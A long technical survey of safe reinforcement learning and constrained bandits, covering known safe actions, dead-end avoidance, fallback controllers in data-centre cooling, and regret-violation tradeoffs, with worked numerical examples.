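No theorem of Amani and colleagues covers this version, but a result in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* suggests how long it would take. In that paper's bandit setting, the learner plays a known safe policy whenever its uncertainty about that policy's safety exceeds half the margin. It does so at most on the order of dβ² log(K/δ) / margin² times, where β is the width of the confidence set. The proof bounds how often a learner can be very uncertain when its uncertainty has only d directions. That reasoning should carry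 over to a safe action that differs from state to state, although the paper proves the bound only for a single policy.

Because β² grows like d, sharing replaces the number of states with roughly d². With five coordinates, d² is 25, whether there are 100 states or a million. With 100 coordinates it is 10,000, so a learner with only 100 states would do better to treat them separately.

Sharing has two further limits. The weights may differ between time-steps, so the company can't use Monday's data to estimate Tuesday's weights unless it knows that the day doesn't matter. The learner would also rely on the linear model most in the states where it has the least data to check the model. State-by-state averages are slow, but they remain correct for an unusual state that the model describes badly.

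### The Frozen Lake test

Amani and colleagues tested the randomised version of SLUCB-QVI on Frozen Lake, a 10 × 10 grid where each move is allowed at most a 0.1 probability of landing on a danger square. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.9 and slips to each side with probability 0.05.

They ran 20 agents for ten episodes of up to 1,000 moves and compared them with CISR, a 2020 method from Turchetta and others in which a teacher intervenes to keep the learner away from unsafe actions. Success rates and returns were "fairly comparable", but each CISR episode had 10,000 moves.

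Because the agent can slip, a move past one danger square has an expected cost of 0.05, a move between two has 0.10, and a move straight into one has at least 0.9. A safe move therefore has a margin of 0.1 or 0.05, and a square with danger on two opposite sides has no strictly safe move. With 1,000 time-steps, the bonus multiplier for these margins is 20,001 or 40,001. The regret bound is then far above 10,000, the largest reward possible in ten such episodes, so it did not guarantee that the agents would do well, though they did.

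The experiment does not test the estimation of margins or show how an agent would identify safe actions. The researchers could name a safe action for each of the 100 squares because they had the map, which an agent on unfamiliar ice would not have.

Limiting the risk of each move also only weakly limits the risk of the whole journey. An agent that crosses from one corner to the opposite corner in 18 moves, each with a risk of 0.1, obeys the limit throughout but has an 85 per cent chance of ending on a danger square.

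### Safe actions that lead to dead ends

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) point out in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* that Amani and colleagues treat only actions as unsafe, not states. In that setting, every state has a safe action, so the learner can check the safety of each time-step separately. Without this guarantee, an action that is safe now can lead to a state with no safe action.

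Suppose the limit on the probability of opting out is 0.05 a day. Sending three messages today has an opt-out probability of 0.04, which is within the limit. But the messages annoy one user in ten so much that tomorrow every plan for these users, including sending nothing, would have an opt-out probability of 0.08. Sending three messages today can therefore leave a user with no safe plan tomorrow.

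Shi and colleagues call a state unsafe if every action in it has some chance, however small, of leading to a transition whose cost is above the limit. On the Frozen Lake, if landing on a danger square breaks the limit, even moving past one is unsafe, because the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of slipping into it.

Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, avoids dead ends by working backwards from the last time-step. It first marks the states it can show to be safe at that step. At the step before, it permits an action only if the action's cost is within the limit and every state that might follow is marked. It continues in this way to the first time-step. In the example, this rules out the three messages today because one possible result is the annoyed user.

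To have a safe action in every state, the learner must know in advance which states can follow each action, although not how probable they are. Shi and colleagues argue that every safe algorithm with sublinear regret needs this knowledge. If the learner wrongly believes that an action may lead to an unsafe state, it never tries the action, which may be the best one. If it wrongly believes that the action can't lead there, it will eventually violate the safety limit. An engineer may be able to list the possible next states for a machine with well-understood mechanics. A company that sends messages to users can hardly do the same, because it can't rule out that some message will infuriate one of them.

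The learner also needs what Shi and colleagues call a seed safe subgraph, a known set of states and actions that contains the starting state and that the learner never leaves while it keeps to the actions in the set. They also assume a known cost for one transition at each time-step. The learner needs no safe action for states outside the set, so this assumption is weaker than requiring one in every state. A company's current policy could supply the set if its records showed every state that its users can reach under that policy.

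Shi and colleagues use a different linear model from that of Amani and colleagues. They argue that in the earlier model every state can eventually be reached from every other, so no algorithm could avoid an unsafe state. This is not true in general. Any finite MDP fits the earlier model if each state-action pair has its own coordinate, including MDPs in which some states cannot be reached from others. Avoiding unsafe states is therefore possible in some of these MDPs, but SLUCB-QVI cannot do it.

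Looking ahead also makes learning harder. The best plan may lead to a state that the learner can't yet prove safe, so the learner can't use the plan even if it knows the current step's cost exactly. LSVI-NEW therefore adds bonuses for uncertainty about later and earlier parts of the route, as well as for uncertain transitions.

An agent can also avoid dead ends by entering a new state only if it can return safely to states it already knows to be safe. Turchetta and others took this approach in 2016 for problems in which each action has a single certain result. The return route gives the agent a safe action in every state it visits, so nobody has to specify one for each state beforehand.

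Requiring the agent to be able to return rules out some journeys that the backward calculation of Shi and colleagues allows. For example, a rover might roll down into a crater where it could work safely until its mission ends but never climb out. It may go if safety only has to last until the end of the episode, but not if it must be able to return. The stricter rule makes sense when no one will put the rover back at its starting point for another attempt.

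### An emergency stop from anywhere

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) accept that the agent may reach a state without a safe action. Their example is a state where every action has a cost of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1. A limit on the total cost of an episode can have the same effect. Wachi and colleagues convert it into a limit on each step, equal to the total limit minus the cost so far. If the total limit is 1 and the agent has accumulated a cost of 0.95, it has no safe action when every action has a cost of at least 0.1.

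Before every move, the MASE algorithm checks the highest plausible cost of each action. If no action is within the limit, the agent makes an emergency stop before it exceeds the limit, and the episode ends. This relies on the assumption that the agent can stop in any state and that stopping always returns it to the starting state.

The algorithm then penalises the move that led to the dead end. The penalty is a constant divided by the smallest uncertainty about the cost of any action there. With a constant of 1, the penalty is 2 when that uncertainty is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.01. The penalty therefore tends to grow during training. This is useful because early on the agent often stops only because it knows too little, and teaching it never to return would be wasteful, while a later stop usually means that the state is a dead end. MASE also recalculates old penalties as its uncertainty shrinks.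 The agent thus learns to avoid dead ends without a list of the states that each action can lead to, though it may have to enter a dead end before it learns to avoid it.

The emergency stop is itself a known safe action that must work in every state the agent reaches. MASE committed no violations in tests on grid-worlds and on Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, but a simulator can return an agent to the start from any position. Wachi and colleagues consider the assumption natural where safety matters most, since human help is better than a violation, but they acknowledge that human intervention can be expensive in hazardous places. For such cases, they suggest that the agent learn its own way back to the start, and leave this to future work.

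### One safe policy for a whole episode

A learner needs much less prior knowledge if the limit applies to the expected total cost of an episode, because it can then start from a single policy whose expected total is below the limit. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, credit Liu and others with early results of this kind in 2021, and Bura and others with a better dependence on the number of states in 2022. Both methods start from a known policy that is strictly below the limit and keep every episode within the limit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* extends the approach to linear models with very many states. It justifies the looser limit with the example of a drone, which can use a lot of energy for a short time but must not run its battery flat.

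Suppose that an episode is one user's month with the app, the limit is an opt-out probability of 0.10 a month, and the present policy has one of 0.06. The company can get this figure from its monthly records without knowing a safe action for any particular state. If one user in 50 becomes angry at some point and half of these opt out whatever the company does, they account for 0.01 of the 0.06, and the policy is still safe. Under a daily limit, there might be no safe action for the angry users, and the learner could not guarantee safety.

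However, the learner can rely on a safe policy only by following it from the start of the episode. If the learner tries a new plan for ten days and then returns to the present policy, the user may be in a state that the present policy never produces, and the figure of 0.06 doesn't apply to her. A safe action in every state is more useful here because the learner can take it at any moment.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) therefore has the learner choose between the safe policy and a promising new one before the episode begins, then follow that choice to the end. Its algorithm, S-OPS, picks the safe policy with probability (w − τ)/(w − c₀), where w is the new policy's highest plausible total cost and c₀ is the safe policy's total cost. This applies the mixing argument to whole policies. A user can opt out only once, so w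 is at most 1, and the learner can start by giving the new policy to about 4 per cent of users. Once the data have lowered w to 0.20, it can raise the share to 29 per cent. The guarantee covers the average over all users, and those who get an unsuitable new policy have it for the whole month.

In LC-LUCB, the safe action always passes the cost test. *Provably Efficient RL* explains that this property doesn't carry over easily to policies, because a policy may be a complicated function of the state rather than a single list of numbers. Even a learner that is told the safe policy's margin must therefore play the policy until it can confirm from its own estimates that the policy is safe.

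### Estimating a policy's margin from whole episodes

*Provably Efficient RL* notes that if the margin is unknown, the learner can estimate it "with a little overhead" by running the safe policy. The paper gives no procedure, but the stopping rule of Amani and colleagues works if each play is a whole episode and each observed cost is the total cost of that episode.

This avoids most of the repetition. A total of H costs, each between 0 and 1, has a noise scale of at most H/2, compared with ½ for a single cost. But if the safe policy stays below the limit by the same margin at each step, its margin over the episode is also H times as large. The two factors cancel, so the policy needs no more episodes than a single state needs plays. With a margin of 0.5 per step and a run of 10,000 episodes, that is 590 to 2,360 episodes, if the learner multiplies the rule's allowance for noise by H. Estimating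 state by state takes that many plays for each of 300 pairs.

Later papers estimate margins from whole episodes, but for policies that the learner finds itself. Stradi and colleagues' second algorithm, CV-OPS, starts without a known safe policy. One part chooses policies to reduce the costs, and another puts weight on whichever limit these policies meet least well. The search ends when the total cost is far enough below the limits to outweigh both the regret of the two parts and the noise. Then, at the start of each episode, the learner randomly picks one of the policies it has played, and it uses this mixture as its safe policy. It estimates the mixture's margin as the average amount by which the costs stayed below the limits, minus an allowance for noise. With high probability, this estimate is no larger than the mixture's true margin and at least half of ρ, the largest margin of any policy.

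The search can break the limit, and the bound on its length grows as 1/ρ⁴, so halving ρ multiplies the bound by 16. A learner with a better regret guarantee could reduce this growth to 1/ρ².

Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, stays within the limit throughout. The original analysis of S-OPS requires the exact cost of the safe policy, but MA-OPS needs only an upper bound on that cost that is below the threshold. A company could get this bound from its records or from an initial period of whole episodes. MA-OPS then looks for a policy with a larger margin than the safe policy it was given.

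MA-OPS first finds the policy whose margin would be largest if all costs were as low as the data allow, and uses that margin as an upper estimate of ρ. It then evaluates the same policy with costs as high as the data allow, which gives a lower bound on the policy's margin. If the lower bound is at least half the upper estimate, MA-OPS adopts the policy as its new safe policy. If its current safe policy already has a margin that large, it keeps that policy. Otherwise, it runs the new policy in a small enough share of episodes to keep the average cost within the limit, and repeats the calculation with the new data.

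The gain can be large when the given policy has a small margin. Let m be the learner's known value of that margin. Leaving out other factors, the regret bound is of the order √K/m for S-OPS and √K/ρ + 1/(mρ) for MA-OPS. With m = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier on √K falls from 100 to 10, but the bound gains a constant term of 1,000. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that keeps to the limit in every episode can avoid either term in the worst case. In their setting, rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes while expected costs stay fixed. A given policy that only just meets the limit then slows learning at the start but need not slow it for the whole run.

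The initial search may still be very slow. The bound on its length also grows with the square of the episode length, the square of the number of states (counted separately at each time-step) and the number of actions. With 100 states at each of three time-steps, four actions and the same margins, the bound is about three billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

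## Doing nothing, stopping or handing over as the safe action

Amani and colleagues' second example of a safe action is a cost-neutral one, such as sending no messages. A machine can also stop, and software can hand control to a person or to an older program. These actions are appealing because they seem safe even without records, but their safety depends on what happens while the learner does nothing.

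### An action that costs nothing by definition

*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) builds the neutral action into the model for its algorithm, Safe-LTS, by requiring the action set to contain the origin, x = 0. The zero action has a cost of 0 whatever the unknown cost weights μ* are, so all five parts of the assumption hold without any evidence about the world.

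Safe-LTS uses LC-LUCB's cost test without the known-cost term. It permits an action x if the estimated cost ⟨x, μ̂⟩ plus the uncertainty β‖x‖ is at most τ. Both terms are 0 when x = 0, so the zero action always passes.

The learner gains no information from playing the zero action, because the information from a round is proportional to the squared length of the action. It has to send some messages to learn about them. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that the proofs for Safe-LTS require the action set to contain a whole ball of radius τ/S around the origin, not only the origin itself, where S is a known upper bound on the length of μ*.

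The first actions within this ball may have to be very short. Suppose τ is 0.05, actions have two coordinates, and S, the noise scale and the penalty λ are all 1. With an error probability of 1 per cent, β is about 4.0 in the first round, so Safe-LTS permits actions up to a length of about 0.012. Each action adds about 0.00015 to the data on its direction, so it takes about 6,500 of them in the same direction to equal the weight of the penalty, which stands in for data at the start. Less noise would allow longer first actions, up to a length of 0.05 in this example.

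Safe-LTS compensates for short steps by making its random draws larger. With a fixed probability, the random term in any given direction has to reach 1 + 2LS/τ, where L is the greatest length of an action, compared with 1 when there is no safety limit. For L = S = 1 and a threshold τ of 0.05, this is 41. The formula resembles the reward bonus in LC-LUCB, but uses the largest possible reward, LS, instead of 1 − r₀, and the whole threshold as the margin.

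### Why a poor reward does little harm

A neutral action has a large shortfall in reward, 1 − r₀, and a large margin, τ − c₀. The shortfall is at most 1, but the margin can be arbitrarily close to 0, and the regret bounds of Pacchiano and colleagues divide by the margin.

With the app's threshold of 0.05, the formulas give these values for three possible safe actions:

| Safe action | Cost c₀ | Reward r₀ | Bonus multiplier | Margin term in the lower bound |
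|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send nothing | 0 | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| Present plan | 0.03 | 0.5 | 51 | 60 |
| A plan close to the limit | 0.049 | 0.8 | 401 | 9,500 |

Sending nothing is the best of the three starting points, even though it earns nothing, because the learner can move furthest from it towards the best action. The plan close to the limit earns the most but is by far the worst starting point. If the remaining uncertainty C about the best action's cost is 0.05, the mixing argument guarantees that the learner can move a third of the way to that action from sending nothing, a sixth from the present plan and only a hundredth from the plan close to the limit.

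Gangrade and Saligrama's regret bound contains a similar ratio, but it measures the shortfall from the best safe action instead of from the maximum reward of 1. If the best safe plan earns 0.9, the ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18 for sending nothing and 0.4/0.02 = 20 for the present plan. It follows that a current policy is a better starting point than an action with no cost and no reward only if its reward per unit of cost exceeds the best safe reward divided by the threshold, here 18. The present plan's reward per unit of cost is 0.5/0.03, or about 17, which is just below 18. If the plan earned 0.6, the figure would be 20 and the plan would be the better choice.

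These comparisons concern only the bounds on learning. LC-LUCB seldom plays the safe action, so that action's poor reward rarely matters. But a learner that knows only that the zero action is safe must start by sending almost no messages, even if the company already earns 0.5 per user. A company that also knows its present plan is safe can avoid this by allowing that plan from the first round and using the zero action for the cost test.

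### Skipping a round under a budget

A neutral action also appears in problems with a budget. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) studies a learner that uses up limited resources and must stop when one runs out. One example is a retailer who tries out different prices while selling a fixed stock to a fixed number of customers. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) adds a null arm that brings no reward and uses no resource except time. For the retailer, the null arm is a price so high that nobody buys.

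Suppose the retailer has 100 coats and expects 1,000 customers, 40 per cent of whom would buy at the best price. If the retailer offered everyone that price, the coats would sell out after about 250 customers. If it offers that price to a random quarter of the customers and the impossible price to the rest, the stock lasts for all 1,000. This is the mixing argument with a safe action that uses no stock.

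Either way, the retailer sells 100 coats, so the null arm is more a tool for the analysis than something the retailer needs. The textbook calls it essential for several key steps in the proofs. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020) treats the null arm's reward and consumption as known exactly. The paper also notes that an algorithm can do without the arm in practice, because whenever it picks the null arm, the user can rerun it until it picks another. This would be dangerous under a stage-wise limit, where the learner may have picked the neutral action because it couldn't show that any other was safe.

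In *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem* (2022), resources can refill, and the null arm means staying idle until they do. The paper assumes that playing the null arm increases the expected supply of every resource. This assumption is another form of strict margin, and it does not always hold. For example, a solar-powered robot that stands still gains charge at noon but loses it at midnight, because its electronics slowly drain the battery.

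If idling doesn't refill every resource, the learner can replace it with a random mixture of actions that does, provided one exists and the learner still has at least one unit of each resource. If no mixture makes every resource grow, some weighted total of the resources never rises on average, whatever the learner does. That total acts like an ordinary budget, and waiting can only delay running out.

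### When doing nothing has a cost

These linear models calculate harm as a weighted sum of the action's components, so the zero action always has zero harm. The models therefore cannot represent harm that occurs without any action.

Suppose the company counts everyone who leaves the app, and 1 user in 100 leaves even without messages. Each daily message adds 0.02 to the probability of leaving, so the present plan of one message a day has a cost of 0.03, as before. A learner that starts near zero messages and sends one every five days will observe a cost of 0.014. Because its model assumes zero cost without messages, it attributes the whole 0.014 to the messages, estimates a cost of 0.07 for one message a day, and wrongly rejects the present plan.

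That error only wastes an opportunity. But if 6 users in 100 leave when the app sends nothing, perhaps because they forget about it, then sending nothing breaks the limit of 0.05 in the first round, even though the model labels it safe. In terms of the assumption, the learner has identified the wrong action as safe and is using a false cost for it.

The company can fix the model by adding a coordinate that always equals 1, whose weight accounts for the users who leave even without messages. But the plan without messages is then (1, 0, 0) instead of the zero vector. The loss of users under this plan equals the new weight, which is unknown, so the company has to estimate it from records or by forced safe play.

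In medicine, too, a dose of zero is neutral if side effects are the only cost, but withholding treatment can be the most harmful choice available if the cost includes the course of the disease. Standard care is then a more plausible safe action. Like a company's current policy, it has a cost of its own, which doctors must know from earlier patients. The lowest dose of a new drug is close to no treatment, so it carries the risk of the untreated disease as well as a little of the drug's own risk.

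### Cooling systems that hand back control

Doing nothing is unsafe when cooling a large building. The neutral action is to hand control back to the conventional program, and engineers have tried this on real equipment.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google and DeepMind installed to control cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose the one expected to use the least energy within a set of safety limits. It discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain, and the local control system checked each instruction before carrying it out. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, which returned the cooling plant to its existing rules.

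If the AI system violated a safety limit, the plant switched automatically and smoothly to a "neutral state". This fallback acts after a violation, whereas the safe action in a stage-wise bandit is meant to prevent one. Prevention depended on the earlier checks and on the engineers' decision to confine the system to a narrow operating range, which reduced the energy savings somewhat. Gamble and Gao report that savings rose from 12 to around 30 per cent in nine months, but not how often the fallback was used or how well it worked.

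*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports later tests of a related system, BCOOLER, at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each test lasted three months. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site than the conventional controller, a set of rules called the Sequence of Operations.

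BCOOLER's safety test resembles the one in LC-LUCB, but no theorem guarantees it. At each step, BCOOLER examined 100,000 candidate actions. It predicted the highest or lowest value that temperatures and other readings would reach, added an allowance for uncertainty, and discarded every action that might break a limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that BCOOLER returned control to the Sequence of Operations when no safe action remained. Luo and colleagues write that the test keeps the readings within their limits only if the prediction model is correct, and they tolerated a small amount of violation.

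Of the five parts of the assumption, availability has the best support. The two controllers alternated, usually daily, so the handover happened dozens of times at each plant, which is more practice than most emergency procedures get. The comparison excluded the first two hours after every handover because the effects of one controller could carry over to the next. During those hours the fallback has to handle conditions left by the other controller, which is when a fallback is most likely to be needed.

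The evidence for existence and strictness is weaker. The engineers had written down 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings, and some combinations of the limits on actions left no permitted action. The Sequence of Operations also broke some of the limits on readings, about as often as BCOOLER did. Some of these limits were too tight, and the researchers revised them with Trane, the company that managed the equipment. Managers could easily judge a particular situation, but they had never had to state every limit precisely. So the Sequence of Operations, which had satisfied its owners for years, was not a safe action under the limits as first written.

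Its cost was also hard to estimate. The researchers had less than a year of records from the conventional controller, and the plants kept changing. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt builds up and regain it at once when cleaned, and temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them, so an estimate of the margin from last summer may no longer hold.

The project also shows that data from a safe policy can reveal little about other actions. The Sequence of Operations follows fixed rules, so many of its settings never varied in the records. Models trained on these data often based their predictions only on the state of the plant, not on the settings. The predictions looked accurate for the old controller but were of little use for choosing new settings. The researchers came to prefer data collected while BCOOLER varied the settings itself, although a plant produces only about 300 observations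 a day.

As of 2026, the survey still classes this work as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. AI is now used more widely to optimise data-centre cooling than it was at the time of those experiments, but Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can expect.

### Systems that can stop and systems that must keep running

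Engineers call a system fail-safe if it becomes safe when it stops working. The safe action for a circular saw, for example, is to switch it off, because the blade can stay stopped indefinitely. A fail-operational system must keep working after a fault. An aeroplane in mid-flight is one example, so its safe action has to be another way of flying.

Many systems can stop safely, but only for a limited time. Suppose a server room is at 22°C, the limit is 27°C, and the room warms by half a degree a minute without cooling. The cooling can stop for ten minutes, or two steps of a controller that acts every five minutes. If the room is at 26°C, the cooling can't stop for even one step. Stopping is therefore safe in some states and not in others, and each minute without cooling brings the room closer to a state where stopping is unsafe. A bandit model doesn't capture this because it treats every round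 as a fresh start.

A system that must keep running needs a second controller that works when the main one has failed. Suppose a cooling system's main controller fails on 1 day in 1,000 and its backup would fail on 1 day in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 day in 100,000. But if one in ten of the main controller's failures comes from a drifting thermometer that also makes the backup fail, both fail on about 11 days in 100,000.

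Automated vehicles combine both kinds of problem. In rules for these vehicles, a minimal risk condition is the stable state, normally a standstill, that a vehicle should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its journey. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available, which may still exceed any fixed threshold. Stopping at once is usually safe in a car park, but a car that stops in its lane on a motorway may be hit from behind, so it has to keep driving until it reaches the hard shoulder.

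To choose between stopping and pulling over, the car must also detect what has happened. After a collision, moving to the side of the road clears the lane, but it could be the worst action if a person is trapped under the car. Staying still may be safe in that state, but a car whose sensors have missed the person can't identify it as the safe action, so the failure that makes a fallback necessary can also lead to the wrong choice of fallback.

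Stopping can cause further harm when many vehicles do it together. One car stopped in a quiet street is a nuisance, but if a fault in a shared service stops hundreds of cars at junctions, they may block an ambulance. The expected harm from stopping therefore depends on how many other cars are also stopping, which a test on a single car would not reveal.

### Refusing, stopping and handing over by AI agents

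An AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer has similar candidates for a safe action. It can refuse a task, stop partway or hand the task over to a person.

Refusing at the start is closest to the zero action, since the agent has changed nothing yet. Whether it is neutral depends on how harm is measured, as with a dose of zero. If the limit covers only harm that the agent causes, refusing counts as no harm. But if a user asks what to do after taking too much of a medicine, a refusal wastes time that may matter, and a broader measure of harm would include that delay.

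Stopping partway through a task doesn't undo the steps already taken. For example, an agent moving customer records between two databases might delete each record from the old one before checking the copy in the new one. If it stops after the deletion, the record may be lost. If it works in small steps and checks each copy before deleting the original, it can stop after any step without losing data. In software, engineers can sometimes create a safe action in every state by designing the task so that each step is complete or reversible.

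Handing over to a person requires somebody with the time and knowledge to take over. Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 tasks a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and hand over 2 per cent of them. About eight cases then arrive every hour. If each takes ten minutes and five people are always on duty, they can deal with 30 an hour. But if an outage makes the agents unsure about 20 per cent of their tasks, about 83 cases arrive every hour and the queue grows by more than 50 an hour. The staff are then overloaded just when the agents most need them, and each agent in the queue needs another safe action while it waits.

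## Learning without a known safe action

A company may have no known safe action. Its present plan may exceed the limit, sending nothing may drive away even more users, and there may be nobody who can take over. The two-world argument rules out a stage-wise guarantee for a learner that knows nothing about safety, so such a company has to find a substitute for the safe action or settle for a weaker guarantee. It can rely on other knowledge about costs, accept some violations, limit only the total cost, or find a helper who knows what is safe.

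### A safe region from a bound on the cost weights

Suppose the learner doesn't know the cost weights μ* of the linear model but does know a number S that their length can't exceed. Then every action of length at most τ/S is safe, because

⟨x, μ*⟩ ≤ ‖x‖ · ‖μ*‖ ≤ (τ/S) · S = τ

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a weighted sum of this kind to the product of the two lengths.

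Suppose each of the app's plans is a pair of numbers, the daytime and night-time messages per day, with true weights of 0.03 and 0.04, so that μ* has length 0.05. With a threshold of 0.05, a company that knew this length could start anywhere within a radius of 1, for example with one message a day. If it knew only that the length was at most 0.1, it could start with one message every other day. With a bound of S = 1, it could start with one message every 20 days.

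In Amani and colleagues' 2019 paper, the learner starts with random actions from such a region. After a fixed number of rounds, T′, it switches to a cost test combined with optimism about its objective, much as in LC-LUCB. A company that doubles S as a precaution has to start with shorter actions, which are less informative, so it needs about four times as many opening rounds for the same precision.

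The regret bound for this method is of order √T if the best safe action is below the limit by a known amount, and T^(2/3) if it is exactly on the limit. In the second case, after T′ random rounds, the learner's estimate of the limit is accurate to within about 1/√T′, and each later round adds roughly that much regret. Total regret is therefore about T′ + T/√T′, which is smallest when T′ is of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. The slower rate probably applies to the app, since its best plan is likely to use up the whole limit.

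*The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (Zibaie, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to many users who share one limit. For example, a company may set electricity prices for customers on the same network without knowing how each will respond, and the network must not be overloaded even on the first day. The coordinator, which is the company in this example, finds the combinations of actions that would be safe for every set of response weights of length at most S. The paper assumes that this safe set contains a ball of radius r, which need not be centred on the zero action. The coordinator draws its first actions at random from a ball inside the safe set.

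The information guaranteed in the least explored direction is about r²/(4Md) per round, where M is the number of customers and d is the number of coordinates per customer, so learning is slower with more customers. The ball may also have to be smaller, because the coordinator must allow for all customers responding at once as strongly as S permits.

The customers in this model also add noise to their responses to keep them private. At a fairly typical privacy setting (ε = 1 and δ = 0.01), the paper's formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 6.2 for responses between −1 and 1. If the responses already have noise of scale 1, the coordinator needs about 40 times as many observations to reach the same precision as without the privacy noise.

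Both papers take S as given. In engineering, S may come from a physical law. For example, a 3-kilowatt heater doesn't supply enough energy to warm 200 litres of well-mixed water by more than about 0.21°C a minute. If the limit is a rise of 2°C, we know without testing that running the heater for nine minutes is safe.

No such law limits how much a message can annoy a user, but the probability of opting out can't exceed 1. If messages never make users less likely to opt out, and the linear model holds for one message of each kind a day, the two weights add up to at most 1, so the length of μ* is also at most 1. This bound requires no data, but it allows only one message every 20 days, which gives 1/400 as much information per user as a daily message would.

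The company could use data from similar apps to choose a smaller S. But if it sets S at 0.1 and the true length is 0.2, an action at the edge of the region can have twice the permitted cost. Such a bound must hold in every direction, including those nobody has tried, so it may be harder to justify than the safety of one familiar plan.

The method also requires the zero action to have zero cost. The extra coordinate that accounts for users who leave even without messages gives every plan a length of at least 1, so a region of radius τ/S contains no plan unless S is at most τ.

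### Giving untested actions the benefit of the doubt

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) studies separate arms with no features in common. No algorithm can explore such arms if every action must meet the safety limit, so the learner is allowed some violations but aims to keep them few. It plays each arm once. In each later round, it plays the arm with the highest plausible reward among those whose lowest plausible cost is at most τ. The paper calls this doubly optimistic play, because the learner gives each arm the benefit of the doubt on both cost and reward. LC-LUCB, by contrast, is pessimistic about cost and rejects an action until the data show that it is safe.

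An unsafe arm fails this test after enough plays, because each play narrows the range of its plausible costs until even the lowest is above τ. The best safe arm almost always passes, because its lowest plausible cost is very unlikely to be above its true cost.

The number of times the learner plays an unsafe arm with cost c grows only like log T. The main term in the bound is log T / d(c‖τ), where

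d(c‖τ) = c log(c/τ) + (1 − c) log((1 − c)/(1 − τ))

measures how easily data can distinguish a probability of c from one of τ. For a threshold of 0.05 and 10,000 users, this term gives the following figures for plans that are more rewarding than the best safe one:

| Opt-out probability | Users who get the plan | Opt-outs above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 446 | 22 |
| 0.06 | 9,280 | 93 |

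The learner drops a plan far above the limit almost at once, but a plan just above it can stay in use for nearly the whole run. Such a plan causes the most excess opt-outs in total, though the extra risk to each user is small. The smaller terms in the bound can add considerably to these figures. If an unsafe plan is also less rewarding than the best safe one, the learner may drop it sooner, because either fault is enough to rule it out.

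Chen and colleagues define the regret in each round as the larger of the reward lost compared with the best safe arm and the amount by which the chosen arm exceeds the safety limit. A high reward therefore can't make up for an unsafe action. They also give a bound on total regret that holds however close the arms are to one another. With ten arms, the bound is about 5,200 over 10,000 rounds, which is weak because the regret can't exceed 10,000. Over a million rounds, it is about 62,000, or 0.06 per round.

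They defend the method with the example of a clinical trial, where a little more nausea than desired may be an acceptable risk for a few patients if it helps to find an effective drug. This is reasonable when earlier tests have ruled out serious harm, but not when a drug could kill, because the learner gives every drug to at least one patient before it has any data.

Liaw and Plaut prove an extreme version of this objection for losses with no upper limit. If the inputs' average distance from familiar cases is infinite, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Doubly optimistic play avoids this only because its losses lie between 0 and 1.

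### Sampling plausible weights

When actions form a continuous range, the learner can no longer keep total violation so small without losing reward. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) shows that the larger of regret and total violation can unavoidably be of order √T, even on problems that look easy, because the learner can't locate the best action exactly. Suppose the best plan sends night-time messages up to the point where the opt-out probability reaches 0.05. After t users, the learner knows that point only to within about 1/√t, so it either stops short and loses reward or goes too far and breaks the limit. Errors of this size add up to about 2√T. Because the lower bound applies only to the larger of the two quantities, it doesn't rule out a method with no violations and regret of order √T.

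Doubly optimistic play also becomes hard to compute in this setting. According to Gangrade and Saligrama, every earlier method that tolerates some violations must solve an NP-hard problem in each round, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. Their alternative, Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling (COLTS), adds random noise to the estimated cost weights as well as to the reward weights, whereas Safe-LTS randomised only the reward weights.

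The noise must sometimes make the best safe action look permissible and at least as rewarding as it really is, or the learner may never try it. With independent noise, this requires a favourable draw for every limit. If each draw were favourable half the time, the draws for ten limits would all be favourable in only one round in 1,024 on average. COLTS instead draws one random vector, adds it to the reward weights and subtracts it from the weights of every cost. A draw that makes an action look more rewarding then also makes it look safer under every limit, and the chance of a favourable draw doesn't shrink as the number of limits grows.

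The method has three variants, and only S-COLTS needs a known safe action. In the table, Δ is how much less reward an action gives than the best safe action, m is the action's safety margin, and the bounds omit constants and logarithms.

| Variant | What must be true | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-COLTS | The learner knows a safe action with a positive margin | (1 + Δ/m) · √(d³T) | 0 |
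| E-COLTS | Some action has a positive margin | (1 + Δ/m) · √(d³T) + d/m⁴, for whichever action makes this smallest | √(d³T) |
| R-COLTS | Some action is within the limit | √(d³T) | √(d³T) |

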